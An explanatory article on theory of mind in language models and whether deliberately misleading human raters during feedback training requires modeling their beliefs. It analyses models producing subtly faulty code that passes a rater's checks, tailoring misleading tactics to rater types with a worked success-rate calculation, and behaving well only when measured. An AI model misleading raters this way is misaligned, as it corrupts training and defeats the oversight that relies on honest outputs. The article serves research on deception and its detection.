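# Theory of mind in language models and the deliberate misleading of human raters

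## What do belief modeling and misleading a rater mean?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict, explain or influence what others do. Psychologists have studied it in children and apes since the late 1970s. In the last few years researchers have also looked for it in large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Part of the interest comes from how developers train these models. People rate a model's answers, and the training makes highly rated answers more common. Raters make mistakes, so the training sometimes rewards a wrong answer because it looked right. A model that could work out what a rater believes might, in principle, cause such mistakes on purpose.

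### Training on ratings

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), human raters label a model's outputs by how well they match the desired behavior, and fine-tuning then uses the labels to make the model produce preferred responses more consistently.

Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for raters, because people are too slow to score the very large number of answers a training run needs. The language model writes two or more answers to a request, and a rater picks the one she prefers. Developers collect many such choices and train the reward model to predict them. The reward model then scores each new answer, and an update to the language model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.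 In a common version, the reward model gives every answer a number *r*, and developers fit those numbers so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))). This formula has no term for whether an answer is correct, so correctness affects training only through the rater's choices, to the extent that she can recognize it.

Suppose a rater asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value in sorted order or, if the list has an even number of entries, the average of the two middle values. The model's program sorts the list and returns the middle value, but when there are two middle values it returns the second instead of averaging them. The rater sees that it correctly returns 2 for 1, 2, 3 and 5 for 5, 1, 9, so she rates it highly. If she had tried 1, 2, 3, 4, the program would have returned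 3 instead of 2.5.

Her testing was arguably reasonable, since two tests catch many bugs and no finite set of tests covers every input. But she gave the faulty program the same rating she would have given one that handled every list, so the update favors it just as strongly. A script that ran the same two tests would have the same effect (researchers have trained models on programs that only had to pass simple tests).

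Here, an answer *misleads* the rater when it leaves her with a false belief about it, in this case that the program computes medians. How the answer came to have that effect is a separate question, and discussing it requires some terms from psychology.

### Ignorance, true belief and false belief

Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, put representation at the center of theory of mind, in which one person represents how another person represents the world. The other person's representation can be missing, right or wrong. Before the rater runs any tests, she is ignorant, because she has no view on whether the program works. After her two tests, she wrongly believes that it works. A true belief and a false one need not involve any difference in the believer. If the program had also handled even-length lists, the same two tests would have given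 her the same belief, and it would have been true.

Tracking what someone doesn't know seems to be easier than tracking what they wrongly believe. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) describes an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds saw an attractive toy put on a high shelf, with a parent either present or absent. When the children later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards its place if the parent had been absent. The children adjusted to what the parent didn't know, but to predict where a mistaken parent would look for the toy, they would also have needed to know what the parent wrongly believed.

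Psychologists test for an understanding of belief with false beliefs because an observer can predict what someone with a true belief will do from the facts alone. Bloom and German credit this argument to Daniel Dennett and other philosophers who commented on early work with chimpanzees. Suppose the chocolate is in the basket and a hungry person believes that it is. An observer with no notion of belief can still predict that she will go to the basket, because the chocolate is there. A prediction based on her belief differs from one based on the chocolate's location only when her belief is false.

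### The two classic tests

The first is the unexpected-transfer test, and its best-known version is the Sally-Anne story. Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the chocolate is there. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original version in 1983, about a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate from a cupboard to a drawer.

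In the unexpected-contents test, or Smarties test, an experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of chocolate sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says Smarties. The experimenter opens the tube to show that it holds pencils, closes it again, and asks what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in it. The correct answer is Smarties, even though the child now knows about the pencils. In another version, the experimenter asks what the child first thought was in the tube, and younger children typically fail to acknowledge that they ever thought it held Smarties.

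Sally's belief was true until the world changed without her knowing, while Mary's was false from the start because the outside of the tube is misleading about what is inside. The rater with her two passed tests is in Mary's position.

*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pools the results of 178 studies and shows that preschool children move from below chance to above chance on such tests as they get older, across countries and many variations of the task. Three-year-olds who fail tend to name the place where the object really is rather than guess, which is why scores can fall below chance. Experimenters usually add control questions (where is the chocolate really? where did Maxi put it?) so that they don't mistake a child who has lost track of the story for one who cannot follow a belief.

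Bloom and German still advise against treating the test as *the* measure of theory of mind. A child has to follow two characters, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Three-year-olds also fail a parallel task about an outdated photograph, which involves no false beliefs. Failure may therefore have little to do with beliefs. They consider success informative, but that claim has also run into problems.

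### Why a true-belief story is needed

A person can answer every Sally-Anne question correctly without considering Sally, by naming the place where the chocolate is not. To detect this shortcut, the experimenter needs a matching story in which Sally's belief is true because she stays in the room and watches Anne move the chocolate from the basket to the box. The right answer is then the box, but the shortcut gives the basket.

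Schidelko and Rakoczy discuss a subtler shortcut, which the psychologist William Fabricius and his colleagues attribute to young children. The shortcut is to assume that someone who does not see something does not know it, and that someone who does not know acts wrongly. Sally did not see the move, so she does not know about it and will go to the wrong place. There are only two places, so the wrong one must be the basket. This answer is correct, but it is reached without considering what Sally believes about where the chocolate is. The shortcut also gives the correct answer in the simple true-belief story, where Sally sees the move, knows about it and acts correctly. It fails if Sally watches the move, steps out for a moment and comes back. On Fabricius's account, her return starts a new scene in which she cannot see the chocolate, so the rule predicts that she will go to the wrong place,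 whereas someone reasoning about her belief would still say the box.

Children do start to fail true-belief stories at about four, just after they learn to pass false-belief tests, and they recover only at around eight to ten. Fabricius concludes that they were using the seeing rule. Schidelko and Rakoczy think the question confuses children because it is so trivial, since an adult is asking about something everybody in the room can see. They tested 165 children aged four to seven. In the most telling condition, one character had a false belief while another, who had left and come back, had a true one. Naming the real location would get only the second character right, and the seeing rule would get only the first, but the children did well on both.

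Fabricius objected that the older children had raised that average. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, responded by restricting the comparison to children who had passed a false-belief screening test, and found that every age group scored at least 75% correct. They acknowledge that their analysis of this condition was formally exploratory. Their answer seems good, though it doesn't settle the question about children. The dispute hardly matters for test design, because the shortcut is enough to pass a false-belief test whether or not any child uses it.

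To "have" theory of mind can mean giving the answers people give, or arriving at them by the kind of computation people use. Giving the same answers does not guarantee the same kind of computation, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) illustrate with a robot in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. Researchers sometimes test for self-recognition by putting a red dot on an animal's forehead and placing it before a mirror, to see whether it touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors register a red dot. The robot would pass the test, but researchers would learn nothing about self-recognition.

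### Orders of belief

Beliefs can be about other beliefs, and the *order* of a belief is the number of nested beliefs, counting the belief itself. In the original story, Sally believes that the chocolate is in the basket, which is a first-order belief. In a variant, Sally peeks through the keyhole and sees the move without Anne noticing. Anne then wrongly believes that Sally believes that the chocolate is in the basket, which is a second-order belief. If Sally realizes that Anne missed her peeking, then Sally believes that Anne believes that Sally believes that the chocolate is in the basket, which is a third-order belief.

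The person answering the question does not add a level. *A theory of mind*, Gross's column for psychology students, gives "I think Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" as a first-order case. An author who counts the "I think" will report every order one higher. A rater's belief about a program, or about which tests are enough, is first order.

### Three ways past the same rater

In the median program example, suppose that raters also like short code. The faulty version lacks the extra lines for even-length lists, so it would score slightly higher than a correct one whenever nobody tries an even-length list. The same faulty program could then reach the rater by three different routes.

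It could be a *fixed misleading tactic*. If most raters try lists of three numbers, programs without the extra lines will win on average over many rounds of training, and the model will end up leaving those lines out for everyone. The habit exploits a general tendency among raters and doesn't depend on anything about this particular rater.

The model could instead respond to a cue about her. Perhaps she wrote "I'm new to programming" in her request, and in training the raters who wrote such things rarely tried an even-length list, while those who used technical vocabulary often did. A model could then learn to give the short program to apparent beginners and the full one to apparent experts. This is *cue-based misleading*, and it may involve an inference about the person. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) addresses threats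 that arise when a model infers a user's characteristics, such as abilities and preferences, and responds to them. But a model can register a trait, such as being a beginner, without representing anything the person believes.

In *belief-targeted misleading*, the model's output depends on its representation of what the rater believes. In this example, the model represents the rater's belief that a program which handles three numbers will handle any list. It uses this to predict which tests she will run, and it produces the faulty program *because* it predicts that her tests will miss the fault.

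She sees the same program on all three routes, runs the same two tests and gives the same rating, so that one exchange cannot reveal which route the model took. The routes come apart when the rater changes:

| | Beginner who thinks three numbers are enough | Beginner who has just learned about even-length lists | Expert who thinks three numbers are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tactic | faulty program | faulty program | faulty program |
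| Cue-based | faulty program | faulty program | correct program |
| Belief-targeted | faulty program | correct program | faulty program |

In the middle column, as in the true-belief story about Sally, the surface stays the same and the belief changes. In practice the two are harder to separate than in the table, because the model needs evidence of the belief, and that evidence can also act as a surface cue. If the rater writes "I always check with three numbers", the sentence is evidence of what she believes, but training could also have taught the model to respond to those words directly with the short program. Changing the belief once would therefore show little. An experimenter would have to change it in several ways that share no wording, such as a colleague's remark about even-length lists, a page of the manual, or a bug the rater ran into last week, and see whether the program changes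 every time.

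## Does misleading someone require a model of what they believe?

All three routes in the median example leave the rater with the same false belief, but only one involves a model of her beliefs. So if theory of mind is a precondition for deception, "deception" has to mean something narrower than causing a false belief. "Precondition" is also ambiguous. Theory of mind could be necessary for deception, or it could just make deception more common or more successful. It could even be sufficient, so that anything that understood beliefs would also deceive. Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence, and it is easy to argue for one and conclude another.

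### The argument for necessity

The classic argument that it does comes from Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner's 1983 paper, which also introduced Maxi and his chocolate. As Keller and Eisenmann summarize it, deceptive action indicates a theory of mind because the deceiver must conceive of the other person's wrong belief as a subgoal. Suppose Maxi wants to keep a rival away from the chocolate. The rival will look in the wrong place if he believes the chocolate is there, so Maxi sets out to give him that belief and then chooses what to tell him. A child who did not understand that people can be wrong about where things are could not plan to create that false belief.

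Wimmer and Perner also tested whether children could follow such a plan. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations, reproduces their abstract. After children were asked where the protagonist would look for an object, the story continued with him wanting either to deceive an antagonist about its location or to tell a friend the truth. Because he doesn't know the object has moved, his attempted lie will send the antagonist to the right place, and his honest advice will send the friend to the wrong one. Of the children who had correctly predicted his search, 85% also got this reversal right. Another group had to work out from a conflict between two characters that one of them was lying. Four- to five-year-olds recognized the lie 28% of the time, and five- to six-year-olds 94%.

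These results concern children's understanding of someone else's deception, not their own ability to deceive. The claim that a deceiver needs to understand beliefs rests on the argument about subgoals, which has a gap. If Maxi has noticed that people go wherever he points, he can plan to send his rival to the cupboard by pointing at it, without considering what the rival believes. His plan would fail if the rival had watched him hide the chocolate, because his rule about pointing doesn't account for what the rival saw. The argument therefore holds only for a deceiver who plans to influence the other person's actions through their beliefs. This is belief-targeted misleading, which by definition requires a model of beliefs.

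### Deception with no plan at all

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception, though nobody supposes that a firefly thinks about what the male believes. In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) use such cases to set up a dilemma. Philosophers usually define human deception by an intention to cause a false belief, which excludes the firefly. But without that requirement, deception is hard to distinguish from error. Low-ranking tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls when no predator is near, which distracts the dominant monkeys and leaves more food for the caller. A capuchin may also give the call because it has mistaken something for a predator, and this misleads the group without being deceptive.

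Artiga and Paternotte separate the two by their history. On the theory of functions they adopt, the function of a trait is the effect that explains why the trait exists. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the function. Something is then deceptive if it meets two conditions:

1. It has the function of causing misinformation, or of keeping someone from acquiring a particular piece of information.
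2. It actually has that effect in the case at hand.

*Photuris* flashes count as misleading because they evolved because earlier flashes fooled males. A capuchin's honestly mistaken alarm call does not, since such calls evolved by carrying information about real predators. When a person lies deliberately, the misleading function comes from the person's intention rather than from natural selection. Theory of mind is therefore only one way for behavior to acquire a misleading function.

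Many biologists distinguish deception from error by requiring that the deceiver gain and the target lose. Artiga and Paternotte reject this requirement, because people tell white lies that benefit the listener, and some lies harm the liar. They also discuss Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with a male called Nikkie and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking, it seems clearly deceptive, even though nobody knows whether Nikkie lost anything by holding back. Dropping the requirement makes it easier to apply the concept to language models, since no one has to decide whether a model has interests that deception could serve.

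Artiga and Paternotte do not discuss trained models, but their account extends to them fairly easily. Feedback training preserves habits because of their effect on the score, much as natural selection preserves traits because of their effect on reproduction. Suppose a model learns to write "tested on all inputs" above programs it has not tested, and raters score these programs higher because they believe the comment. The habit persists *because* it misleads, so it is deceptive in the functional sense even if the model does not represent the rater's beliefs. The median program is a harder case. Its missing lines raise the score because raters like short code, and the rater's false belief only protects the program from a penalty. Misleading the rater could be part of the function of omitting the lines, or only a condition for the omission to persist. The definition doesn't obviously settle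 which.

A possible objection to the functional view is that functions take a long time to establish, while deceptive traits are unstable because their targets keep getting better at detecting them. Artiga and Paternotte reply that a function can depend on what has maintained a trait in the recent past. If they are right, a training run could be long enough to give a habit a function. Philosophers still disagree about the functional view. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) was meant to defend a theory of deception as manipulation, but its author gave up that theory partly because of Artiga and Paternotte's arguments. *Deception as Mimicry* refines the functional theory in response to objections from Birch and from Fallis and Lewis.

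### Intention without a representation of belief

Defining deception by intention might seem to make theory of mind necessary again. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed such a definition for AI systems in 2023, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the proposition, and S does not believe the proposition.

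Every term in this definition refers to behavior. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so that it would be willing to switch to the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

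Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gains 2 points if T does not attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

In equilibrium S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. When S is weak, defending earns it 2 points because T stays away, while retreating would earn it only 1 because T would attack. T acts as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak, so by the definition T falsely believes that S is strong. If T were certain never to attack, a weak S would retreat and earn 3 points. S therefore defends in order to prevent the attack, which makes it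 a deceiver.

S intends to influence T's decision but does not aim to change T's belief. Only an observer applying the definition of deception needs to consider that belief. S's behavior is also crude, since it defends in every round whatever its type. Sahbane and colleagues trained S with a minimal form of reinforcement learning against a T whose policy never changed, and S learned to deceive when they did nothing to prevent it. This training did not require S to represent T's mind. Under this definition, a fixed misleading tactic can therefore be intentional deception.

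Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, set a more demanding standard for deception. They adapt Mitchell and Thompson's scale of animal deception. *Passive* deception is always present, like a stick insect's camouflage. *Conditioned* deception responds to the situation, but an instinct or a learned reaction can explain it. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened. *Tactical* deception is done for its effect on another's mental state, as when a poker player bluffs. A fixed misleading tactic is close to passive deception, cue-based misleading is conditioned, and belief-targeted misleading is tactical.

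One of Smith and colleagues' examples of conditioned deception is a language model that researchers fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. The model singles out a person and gives her false information, but it is probably just producing a trained response, not trying to get Alice to believe anything in particular. To test whether the dog is doing more than this, they suggest watching what it does when its owner is clearly skeptical. If it keeps whining regardless, that is some evidence of conditioning.

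Smith and colleagues want to detect tactical deception in particular because developers have other tools for the simpler kinds. Flattery, for example, shows up in a model's outputs, so developers can measure it and train against it. But a model that reasoned about what its developers believed might behave well whenever they were measuring.

### What children's lies show

Researchers can test these claims by checking whether children start lying when they come to understand false beliefs, at about four. Lying seems to start earlier. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* puts the first lies at around two or three, and none of Wimmer and Perner's three- to four-year-olds answered both false-belief questions correctly. These early lies may be very simple, though. A child who denies eating a biscuit may have learned only that saying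 "no" sometimes prevents a scolding.

Researchers disagree about whether children under four can deliberately lead someone into a false belief. *Small-scale deceit* (1989), a study of 50 children aged two and a half to five playing a hide-and-seek board game, disputed the claim that a cognitive deficit prevents children from doing this before about four. Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) tested nobody under four in their work on planting false beliefs, because younger children typically cannot deceive others and need extensive training before they use deception systematically to win a game.

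The best evidence that theory of mind contributes to lying comes from a training experiment reported in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding et al., 2015). Children about three years old hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and looked under whichever cup the child pointed to. A child could keep the candy only by pointing to the empty cup, and needed ten candies to earn a favorite sticker. The researchers selected 42 children who had told the truth on all ten trials.

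They randomly assigned these children to one of two training programs, each with six sessions on alternate days. One group worked on theory of mind, with exercises that included an unexpected-contents test using a pencil box. The control group practiced reasoning about quantities. Afterwards, the children with theory-of-mind training did better on belief tasks and began to deceive consistently in the candy game, while the control group was significantly less inclined to lie. The difference lasted for more than a month.

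Because the children were randomly assigned to their training, the result supports a causal claim. It also suggests that they learned something fairly general, since an exercise about a pencil box changed how they behaved with cups and candy. But the result supports only the claim that theory of mind helps children lie, not that lying requires it, because the control children still lied, just less. As the Association for Psychological Science notes, it is also unclear from the findings which part of the training had the effect.

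A child could win the game without thinking about beliefs. The experimenter always trusted the child's gesture, so pointing to the empty cup would have earned a candy every time. These 42 children did not learn that rule even after losing ten times in a row. For a learner with so little practice, understanding what other people think may be the quickest way to discover a tactic that trial and error would find only slowly. A language model gets a very large number of scored answers, so it may need that understanding far less to find such a tactic.

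The wider evidence on children shows a modest connection between theory of mind and lying. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged two to fourteen and found a correlation of 0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so differences in theory of mind go along with roughly 5% of the variation in lying. The studies' measures of lying included whether children understood lies, told them when asked to, told them spontaneously or kept them up.

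*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* treats theory of mind as a requirement for successful lies, citing experiments in which better liars also did better on theory-of-mind stories. If it were a requirement, children without the ability would never lie successfully, and a correlation of this kind cannot establish that.

It also matters which part of theory of mind a study measures. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four on average. Lying developed faster in children who understood that people want different things and that people don't know what they haven't had access to. The ability to suppress an impulse also predicted faster development, but understanding false beliefs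 did not. Perhaps a young liar mainly needs to understand that the other person doesn't know the truth, which two-year-olds seem to manage in simple situations. More lying also predicted later improvement in understanding how beliefs affect emotions, so a correlation at a single point in time could come partly from practice at lying.

Understanding false beliefs may matter more once a liar is questioned. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors Involved in Primary School-age Children's Cheating and Lying Behavior* reviews work in which first-order false-belief understanding predicted telling a lie, while second-order understanding predicted avoiding later remarks that would give it away. A language model would need to avoid such remarks with a rater who asks follow-up questions, but not with one who reads an answer once and scores it.

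The training experiment shows that a learner that already has something to gain from deception can start deceiving once it understands beliefs better, which gives developers a reason to watch for the same effect in language models. But it cannot show that a language model would need such understanding to deceive, because the model has read enormous numbers of written lies and can practice far more than any child. A comparable experiment would train one copy of a model on false-belief problems and another on equally hard problems that don't involve minds, then reward both for getting a rater's approval and compare how often each misled the rater.

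Sufficiency is the least plausible of the three claims, because a person who can tell what a student wrongly believes can use that knowledge to correct her. Sahbane and colleagues tried to prevent deception by removing S's influence over T's decision during training. S became honest in the war game. But in another game, where S could earn points only by signaling a number that T was trying to guess, the same change kept S from learning anything useful. A system can use its influence over what someone else does to teach or to deceive, and which one it learns depends on what it gains from each.

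### What knowing the rater is worth

If a model of the rater is helpful without being necessary, one can ask how helpful. Let *q*(*m*, *t*) be the probability that misleading tactic *m* fools a rater of type *t*. A model that cannot tell raters apart does best with the single tactic that has the highest average success. A model that knows each rater's type can choose the best tactic for her. The gain from targeting is the difference:

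E_t[max_m *q*(*m*, *t*)] − max_m E_t[*q*(*m*, *t*)]

E_t is the average over rater types, weighted by how common they are, and max_m selects the most successful tactic. The difference is never negative, because a model with access to the rater's type can still use the best fixed tactic on everyone. It is zero when one tactic is at least as good as every other for every type.

Suppose half of raters are testers, who run a program on a few inputs, and half are readers, who rely on the explanation that comes with it. Tactic 1 is to write a program that fails only on inputs people rarely try. Tactic 2 is to write a program with more obvious faults and give it a very convincing explanation.

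| | Testers | Readers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic 1 | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Tactic 2 | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| Better tactic for each type | 60% | 70% | 65% |

The best fixed tactic is to use tactic 2 on everyone, which succeeds 45% of the time. Perfect targeting succeeds 65% of the time, a gain of 20 percentage points.

In practice the model would have to guess. Suppose it guesses a rater's type correctly with probability *a*, whichever type she is, and always acts on the guess. When it is right, it succeeds 65% of the time on average. When it is wrong, it uses tactic 2 on testers and tactic 1 on readers, and succeeds only 15% of the time. Its overall success rate is 65*a* + 15(1 − *a*), or 15 + 50*a* percent, which exceeds 45% only if *a* is above 0.6. A model that guessed at random would succeed 40% of the time, which is worse than treating everyone the same. So a weak ability to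 read raters might bring no advantage, and training would then not favor acting on it. If adapting the answer also lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points, say because the adapted answers were clumsier, the threshold would rise to 0.7.

These figures compare one misleading tactic with another and leave out honest answers. If the model could easily write a correct program that nearly every rater approved of, neither tactic would be worth using. Targeting becomes worthwhile when correct answers are hard to produce and raters miss different things.

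In the formula, *t* can be anything that varies between raters and affects which tactic works, not just a belief. It could be a technical word in the request that testers tend to use. Suppose such a cue identifies the rater's type 80% of the time. A language model that only reacts to the cue succeeds 55% of the time, which achieves half of the possible gain. Modeling the rater's beliefs could add at most another 10 percentage points, from raters whom the cue misclassifies, such as the beginner who has just learned about even-length lists.

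## Do language models pass false-belief tests?

Language models did poorly on the standard false-belief stories until about 2023 but have passed them since. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* describes an experiment in which people answered 90–100% of the questions correctly, while GPT-3, the OpenAI model family that preceded ChatGPT, got at most 60% right.

Kosinski (2023) started the debate with *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. He first reported that davinci-003, an OpenAI model from November 2022, scored 93%, which *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares to the level of a nine-year-old. After reviewers commented, he made the test stricter by removing confounds and adding controls, and the scores fell as a result. Davinci-003 scored 35% and GPT-4 scored 90%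 in an intermediate version, and they scored 20% and 75% in the final one.

### Forty new stories

The final test has 40 tasks, half of them unexpected-transfer and half unexpected-contents. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models' training data ended before September 2021. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate." She reads the label but doesn't look inside. The model then has to complete one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and another about what she tells a friend on the phone that the bag contains. GPT-4 completed the first with popcorn and the second with chocolate in all 1,000 runs.

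Three control stories give Sam a true belief. She looks inside before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin calls to tell her about the popcorn. Kosinski also reversed all four stories by swapping popcorn and chocolate. Each of the eight stories had two test sentences, and a model solved the task only if it got all 16 right. GPT-4 was least certain when Sam had looked inside, and still had her report chocolate in 11.5% of those runs.

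This rule is demanding, since someone guessing between the two words would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting all 16 right. If errors were independent, a model that solved 20% of the tasks, as davinci-003 did, would complete about 90% of single sentences correctly, and one that solved 75%, as GPT-4 did, about 98%. (The real figures may be lower, because errors probably aren't independent. A model that misreads a control is likely to misread its reversed version too.) The gap between the two models may therefore be smaller on single sentences than on whole tasks.

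Kosinski compared GPT-4 to six-year-olds using results from past studies. The children in those studies answered questions about different stories and were scored differently, so the match in age is only approximate.

### People and models on the same tests

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave the same tests to language models and people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They ran GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, through each test in 15 separate chats, and recruited 250 people, about 50 per test. People and models all scored close to perfect on false belief. Five of 51 people made one error each on the newly written stories, usually because their answer was vague ("He'll look in the room").

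When everyone scores near 100%, the test can't show who is better. The control stories were also weaker than Kosinski's. In the true-belief version, the second character moves a different object, so the first character's object stays where it was. The right answer is therefore the original place in both versions, and a model that always named the original place would pass. Strachan and colleagues included this control to interpret failures, by catching a model that just names the last place mentioned, and it does less to rule out passing by a shortcut.

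GPT-4 also did better than people at recognizing irony, at understanding hints, and on a set of stories involving things like misdirection. It did worse than people at recognizing a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realizing it. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer is no, but GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't make this clear.

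This could mean that GPT-4 had failed to infer what Lisa knew, couldn't choose between several explanations, or favored the right one but wouldn't commit to it. To distinguish between these possibilities, Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered perfectly, which suggests that it had been too cautious. The researchers think this caution may have come from training intended to stop models from making things up.

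LLaMA2-70B had the opposite problem. It beat people on the original test, but in every one of those stories the speaker doesn't know, so a model that always attributes ignorance gets full marks. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that she did, or gave no indication. They compared the models with 900 new participants. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction both when the remark suggested ignorance and when it suggested knowledge. LLaMA2-70B gave much the same answers whether the speaker seemed to know or there was no indication, so its high score probably came from a bias towards ignorance.

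### Wider tests and where models still trail

False-belief stories were among the easier items for models. On *ToMBench* (2024), which covers eight kinds of theory-of-mind task, GPT-4 outscored people on false belief but scored about ten percentage points below them overall. The paper concludes that beating people on particular tasks does not amount to human-level theory of mind.

Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test, *CogToM*, with 8,513 multiple-choice questions of 46 kinds, most of them adapted from psychology. They gave these to 22 models, asking each question five times with the four options in different orders. The Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, and by late 2025 the best models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%. Average scores were mostly 90–100% on the kinds of question that earlier benchmarks had used, but below 60% on many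 of the newer kinds.

Models did worst on questions about perception, such as what another person can observe in a shared environment. The median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that something about a wrong option led models to choose it. The Sally-Anne story states that Sally left the room, so the reader doesn't have to work out what she could see. When a model has to work out what someone could see, it may get the person's belief wrong because it got the perception wrong.

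Tong and colleagues do not report a separate score for people. Human annotators settled the correct answers, so a model that scored 80% agreed with them on 80% of the questions. GPT-5.1 generated most of the questions, and the team revised or dropped any where its answer differed from the annotators'. This could have slightly raised GPT-5.1's score. But all the models had to answer immediately, and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps first, were getting near-perfect scores on standard stories by 2026.

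All of these tests use questions about characters in a story. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead had models play games against an opponent, in 2,099 separate runs, and compared them with 251 people. In the first of two games, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Participants played 150 rounds against a program that adapted to what they seemed to expect, so they had to anticipate its choices to do well.

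GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 earned clearly less under ordinary instructions. When Sohail and colleagues had these three models predict the employer's move before choosing their own, all three improved, and GPT-4.1 reached the human level. These gains aren't clear evidence that the instruction got them to model their opponent, because Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance. Groups that switched between working and shirking more often also tended to earn more, so part of the gain may have come from being harder to predict, which doesn't require modeling the opponent.

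The second game, a form of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent reasoned at one of three depths, provides stronger evidence. For the models, Sohail and colleagues replaced the three moves with arbitrary letters, because models have biases in the ordinary game. GPT-5 adjusted to the opponent's depth and did better than the human players. The data are from August to October 2025, so newer models may do better still.

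### What a pass could rest on

Language models do more than reproduce published answers to false-belief tests. The Sally-Anne story and its variants appear in many papers and textbooks, so a model could reproduce the answers from its training data. But Kosinski's stories postdated nearly all of the training data, and Strachan and colleagues found near-perfect false-belief scores on their new items too.

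But a new story about popcorn still follows an old pattern, which the model may have learned. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to *PNAS*, the journal that had published Kosinski's final version. Models learn from text and feedback produced by people who have a theory of mind, so a model could match human answers by recognizing patterns. Given the sudden jump in scores, Pang and colleagues also think developers had probably trained newer models on such tasks or engineered the models to solve them.

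The jump alone seems like weak evidence of deliberate training, since newer models improved abruptly at many things. Kosinski prefers another explanation, that the ability emerged as a byproduct of learning language. Pang and colleagues propose ways to find out. If the container in the story is transparent, the character can see what is in it, and a model that still attributes a false belief is probably following the familiar pattern. GPT models have failed stories of this kind. But they could have learned the pattern from ordinary text or from deliberate training, and the failure doesn't show which. Another proposal is to write tasks whose whole structure differs from anything published, which is harder than changing names and objects.

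A model might also follow the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. This gives the right answer for Sally whether or not she watches the move. The rule requires keeping track of what each character has seen, but not any notion of belief. It gives no answer when the cousin phones Sam, who has never seen inside the bag, so Kosinski's control rules out this simple version. One could extend the rule to what people last saw or heard, and further extensions would presumably cover more cases, until following the rule was hard to tell apart from tracking beliefs.

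Most of these extensions still wouldn't help with the rater from the median example, because her belief that three numbers are enough is a generalization about programs and didn't come from where she last saw something.

Finally, the narrator tells the model what is in the bag, what is written on the label and that Sam didn't look inside. A child who hears the same story also has to set aside her own knowledge that the bag contains popcorn, which is a large part of what makes the test hard. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a model without a perspective of its own may not face that difficulty. If so, a pass by the model would be less impressive than one by a child.

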